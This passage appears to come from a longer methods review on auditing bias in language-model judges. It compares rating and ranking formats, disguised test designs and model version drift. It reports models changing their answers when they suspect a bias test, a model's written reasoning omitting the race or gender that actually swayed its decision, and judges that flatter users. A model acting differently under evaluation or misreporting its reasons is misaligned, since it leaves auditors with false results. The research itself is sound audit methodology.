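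This matters more because employers differ a lot. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 large companies, covering up to 125 jobs at each. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points between companies. The fifth of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the replies that Black applicants lost. Men and women got replies equally often on average, but the gap between them had a standard deviation of 2.7 points, because some companies favoured men and others women.

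Averaging a label effect over several language models raises the same problem. Suppose three judges have label effects of 0, 0.1 and 0.8 points, for an average of 0.3. If they handle 80%, 15% and 5% of all texts, the average effect on a text is about 0.06. If the shares are reversed, it is about 0.66. Authors can't avoid a biased judge if a journal chooses it for them. Users who choose their own chatbot might seek out one that praises their work, and would then get more flattery than the average model produces.

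### Rating appeals singly or ranking them together

Earlier audits gave conflicting results on whether language models favour or penalise minority applicants, sometimes for the same model. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) tested whether question format could explain the conflict. Lukk wrote 75 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education and combined them with names that signal race and gender. Fourteen models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked several appeals by priority, and divided $10,000 among them.

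The table compares each group with white claimants and gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A negative number in the last column means a lower priority.

| Names | Rating (points) | Ranking (positions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black | +0.09 (0.05 to 0.14) | No clear difference |
| Hispanic | +0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) | −0.044 (−0.090 to 0.002) |
| Asian | +0.05 (0.005 to 0.09) | −0.067 (−0.116 to −0.017) |

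Only Asian names clearly gained in one format and lost in the other. The effects are also small. A loss of 0.067 positions is equivalent to dropping one place in about one list out of 15.

The typical model always gave every claimant the same amount when the appeals differed only in names that signalled race. Grok 4.20 was the main exception. When the appeals also described different situations, the typical model split the money equally only 2% of the time, and the average gap between racial groups rose from $36 to $121. Lukk concludes that tests with near-identical cases understate bias.

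Some of that rise could be due to chance. Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap and ignored its direction, so random differences couldn't cancel out. If no model had any bias, but chance gave the measured gaps a standard deviation of $100, their average size would still be about $80. A model that splits the money equally adds no random differences to the average.

### The same question in hiring, lending and triage

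In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in job applications, credit files and emergency patients' records. They combined 12 profiles of each kind with 40 names. Five models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B) answered 40,726 requests, including follow-up tests. The models rated a profile from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four profiles, with ties allowed.

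None of the 36 planned contrasts was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They covered four group comparisons (Black, Hispanic and Asian names with white names, and women's names with men's) in every combination of three domains and three formats. The main test compared the gap between Black and white names in hiring when the format was rating with the gap when it was ranking. The estimated difference was 0.01 standard deviations, but the interval, from −0.15 to 0.17, was wide enough to include a reversal as large as the one Lukk reported.

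Other comparisons were more precise. These are the gaps between Black and white names in hiring:

| Format | Gap | 95% interval | Equivalence limit | Bound set in advance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rating (points) | +0.047 | 0.002 to 0.092 | 0.084 | 0.090 |
| Ranking (positions) | +0.008 | −0.044 to 0.060 | 0.052 | 0.067 |

The equivalence limit is the end of the 90% interval further from zero. Vohra and Ravikiran took their bounds from Lukk's published effects, and both limits fall within those bounds. They disclose that the ranking figure includes rankings they added after seeing an inconclusive first result.

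The ratings contradict Lukk less than "none of 36" suggests. Black names gained 0.047 points in hiring and 0.045 in lending, and both intervals exclude zero before the correction. The hiring estimate is about half Lukk's 0.09, but the difference is within the margin of error. The gain in triage was only 0.003 points.

The rankings don't fully refute Lukk either. The clear penalty in Lukk's rankings was for Asian names, but the precise hiring result compares Black names with white ones, and Lukk found no ranking penalty in that comparison. In lending and triage, the rankings could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.132 and 0.232 positions, respectively, which are at least about twice the published penalty. Allowing ties could also matter, because a preference too weak to stop a model from reporting a tie might still decide a forced ranking.

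Vohra and Ravikiran also tested Lukk's original appeals on their five models. Asian names lost 0.064 positions, almost the same as the published 0.067, but the interval, −0.173 to 0.044, includes zero. The reversal may therefore be real for charity appeals and absent or smaller in hiring. Settling this would require a larger test of Asian names that uses both kinds of material and both ranking rules.

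### Can the test find an effect that is there?

Vohra and Ravikiran checked the sensitivity of their test by planting gaps of known size in the triage rankings:

| Planted gap | Measured gap | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The measured gaps follow the planted ones, but the two smallest, which are closest in size to Lukk's effects, can't be distinguished from zero.

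In an authorship test, a researcher could add 0.1 or 0.3 points to the recorded scores under one label and check that the analysis recovers the difference. This doesn't show whether the judge model processed the label. To check that, the researcher can include a label that ought to change the score, such as "An examiner found a serious error in this proof."

Listing a profile first moved it up 0.11 positions (interval 0.03 to 0.18), or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic gap in the rankings was 0.049 standard deviations, though the difference between these two effects could be due to chance.

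In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four models on 210 résumés in six formats. They too found that the order of two résumés significantly changed which one a model chose. Names, including Indian surnames that signal caste, had little or no effect. Numerical scores generally reflected changes in qualifications better than pass/fail verdicts did, which is another reason to ask for scores in an authorship test.

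If real users ask the judge to compare texts, the test should too, and it should present every pair in both orders. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), a protocol for auditing demographic bias, swaps the order of the options and reads the probability that the model gives each. Probabilities can reveal a preference too weak to change the answer.

### Does the model recognise the test?

When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models one application under four names of different races, the models ranked all four equally every time. They also tied every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties don't show any special caution about race, such as recognising a test of racial bias and hiding a preference. Equal ranks are a sensible answer for equally good applications, and the instructions allowed them.

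This also weakens Lukk's argument that equal splitting was specific to race and gender. Lukk's evidence was that models rarely split money equally between appeals that differed only in the cause of the person's need. But the cause may be a reason to give someone more or less money, while a hobby is not, so the hobby is a better control. Lukk does mention that models may split the money equally because it is the right thing to do.

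To measure recognition, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model its earlier request in a new session and asked what the request was for. In one version, the model chose from a list that included a test of fairness or demographic bias, and in the other, it answered in its own words. The table shows how often the models identified the request as a fairness or bias test.

| Applications in the request | From a list | In own words |
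| --- | --- | --- |
| Identical, with names of different races | 100% | 89% |
| Identical, with different hobbies or neighbourhoods | 100% | 89% |
| Of varying quality, with names of different races | 70% | 2% |
| Of varying quality, with names from one group | 74% | 5% |

The requests in the last row contain no demographic contrast, yet the models called 74% of them fairness tests when the list offered that answer, so the list evidently prompts it. The free answers may understate how often models recognize a test, since a model can detect signs of one without mentioning them.

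Authorship tests usually show the judge one text at a time, so the most relevant figures are those for requests with a single application. When the models answered in their own words, they never called these requests fairness tests. When they chose from the list, Claude Sonnet 5 called them fairness tests 10% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96%.

Knowing that it is being tested can change a model's behaviour. In one experiment in *Value Leakage* (2026), the researchers began every prompt with a note saying that it was part of an evaluation, and this greatly reduced the measured bias. Without the note, most models gave little or no sign of suspecting a test, so the result doesn't show that models often recognise tests without being told.

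Suspicion of a test could also distort a result in the other direction. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) describes a model that had to choose whom to save after seeing biased examples. The model reasoned that the question might be a test of bias, and that it could choose one option to show that it valued Nigerian lives equally. A model that overcorrects like this would seem to favour the group it was trying not to harm.

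An authorship test can include the same kind of note in half of its calls. If the note shrinks the label effect, the effect measured without the note may also be too small, because the judge may already have treated those calls as a test.

### Hiding the comparison

A disguised design hides the comparison by varying other things in each request and balancing them across the whole set. Suppose a researcher wants to compare four groups of names in rankings of four applications. Four requests could be arranged like this:

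| Request | Weakest application | Second weakest | Second strongest | Strongest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | White, listed 1st | Black, 2nd | Hispanic, 3rd | Asian, 4th |
| 2 | Black, 3rd | White, 4th | Asian, 1st | Hispanic, 2nd |
| 3 | Hispanic, 4th | Asian, 3rd | White, 2nd | Black, 1st |
| 4 | Asian, 2nd | Hispanic, 1st | Black, 4th | White, 3rd |

Each group appears once at every level of quality and once in every position on the list. A general preference for strong applications or for the first one listed therefore affects all four groups equally. Statisticians call this arrangement a Graeco-Latin square, and both Lukk and Vohra and Ravikiran used designs of this type.

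Vohra and Ravikiran added a placebo version, in which they took all the names from the same group and sorted them into meaningless "groups". Any gap between these placebo groups shows how large a difference the design produces by chance. Lukk's $121 figure needs to be compared with a placebo gap of this kind.

The disguise makes the estimates less precise, because each request now contains real differences in quality as well as in names. With 150 sets of hiring applications, the interval for the gap between Black and white names extended about 0.11 positions either side of the estimate. Reducing that to 0.05 took 750 sets.

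A disguised design also depends on balancing names across stronger and weaker applications, which Vohra and Ravikiran failed to do in a side experiment on whether rewording the instructions changed the ratings. The program that assigned names gave Black names to weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original instructions, compared with 3.39 for those with white names. As a result, applications with Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower under one new wording. When the researchers compared ratings of the same applications, the new wording changed the gap by −0.01, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.06. A new run with properly balanced names gave +0.01.

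The program had assigned names on a fixed schedule that happened to line up with the list of applications. This mistake is easy to make. If a program repeatedly cycles through six essays in order while alternating between "I wrote this" and "A colleague wrote this", essays 1, 3 and 5 will always be labeled as the user's. Testing every essay under every label prevents this, but the problem can return if some calls fail or the analysis covers only some of the texts. Before comparing labels, a researcher should check that the texts under each label have the same average blind score.

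### Adding the details of a real task

Test prompts are usually much shorter than the prompts companies use. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that adding realistic details can bring back a bias that seemed to be gone. They asked models whether to interview applicants whose résumés differed only in signals of race or gender, and always told the models not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the gaps between groups were close to zero.

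They then added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

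Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that condition because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. In 63 cases where the applicant's race or gender changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, its written reasoning never mentioned either as a reason.

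The added details may have strengthened the models' preferences, or they may have moved more applicants close to the cut-off, where a slight preference changes more decisions. Collecting scores as well as yes-or-no answers would help separate the two explanations. Either way, results from the simple prompt poorly predicted how many Black and white applicants would get interviews under the longer one.

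These models date from 2024 and 2025. Vohra and Ravikiran found no clear bias in newer models, but they used minimal prompts, so the newer models might still show bias in the more realistic test. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that their own prompts usually lacked a detailed job description, which a real employer would include.

### When the model changes

Even a realistic test can give results that don't hold for later models. In the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white-sounding names, but GPT-4o-mini (2024) favoured Black-sounding names by 0.61 percentage points, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while most of the later models in the audit favoured women.

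Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, repeated one audit three times over 13 months, using 248,400 calls. The models decided whether and how much to invest in a start-up, with only the founder's name and university changed. Of the four models in the September 2025 audit, two had been retired a year later and a third was no longer available through the same service. The fourth still had the same name, but its bonus for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth.

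The direction of the effect lasted longer than its size. Founders from elite universities received more money in all 16 runs across the three dates, including those with replacement models. (A university can be evidence of ability, so some of the bonus may be justified.) An audit's finding about which group a type of model favours may therefore still hold after its figures are out of date. New York City accepts an audit of an AI hiring tool for up to a year, but none of the providers whose policies Facchini examined promised 12 months' notice of a change.

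Changes of version also affect how models judge writing. *LLM Judges as Raters* compared older and newer models on 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's school-leaving exam, marked out of 1,000:

| Change of model | Change in average score |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
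| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

If Sonnet 4.5 scored a student's first draft and Sonnet 4.6 scored the second, the score could easily have fallen even though the essay had improved. Scoring the same 20 essays with both model versions was enough to detect four of the five changes reliably. Detecting the smallest change took about 100 essays.

A model's overall harshness largely cancels out in a paired authorship test, but a new version of the model can change the label effect itself. A researcher should therefore also rerun a fixed set of texts under both labels. Suppose repeated scores of the same text under the same label have a standard deviation of 0.3, and the change in the label effect has a standard deviation of 0.2 across texts. If the researcher scores each text six times under each label with each version, 20 texts are enough to detect a change of about 0.2 points in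 the average label effect, and 80 texts are enough to detect a change of 0.1.

### From applicants' names to authorship labels

A model that ignores the race suggested by a name may still favour its user's essay. Developers have worked specifically on racial and gender bias, and the examples of fair treatment used to train a model may not include any where the user says "I wrote this." The available figures also suggest that authorship labels can matter more than names. In the hiring ratings by Vohra and Ravikiran, a Black-sounding name was worth about 1% of the scale's range. In the story-constraint experiment by Chae and colleagues, the label "your own selection" was worth about 7% more than "another language model". The models and tasks differed, so this comparison is rough, but it is a good reason not to infer the size of one effect from the other.

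The direction of the effect doesn't transfer either. Recent models often favour minority applicants, but that doesn't predict whether they will favour a famous scientist, a student or an AI. An author who is penalised in rankings of charity appeals won't necessarily do worse when a judge compares two essays.

The evidence that an audit's design can change its result does carry over. A judge that gives users' essays an extra half point when scoring them one at a time might show no preference in a ranking that allows ties, or a strong one in a forced choice. If a teacher will use the scores and an editor will use a ranking, the test has to include both formats.

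The test should also use the instructions that the model gets in real use. A journal could take the full prompt of its refereeing tool, including the criteria and acceptance rate, and change only the author line on a sample of past submissions that the model is unlikely to recognise. Popov put the names in filenames, so someone who pastes text into a chat should also test names in pasted text.

Authorship tests have a practical advantage over tests of racial bias because people often tell a chatbot that they wrote something, so the label needn't look suspicious. A request for just a number, with no reason given, may still look like a test. Researchers can make the requests more natural by copying how real users ask for feedback, and then extract the score or recommendation from the full reply.
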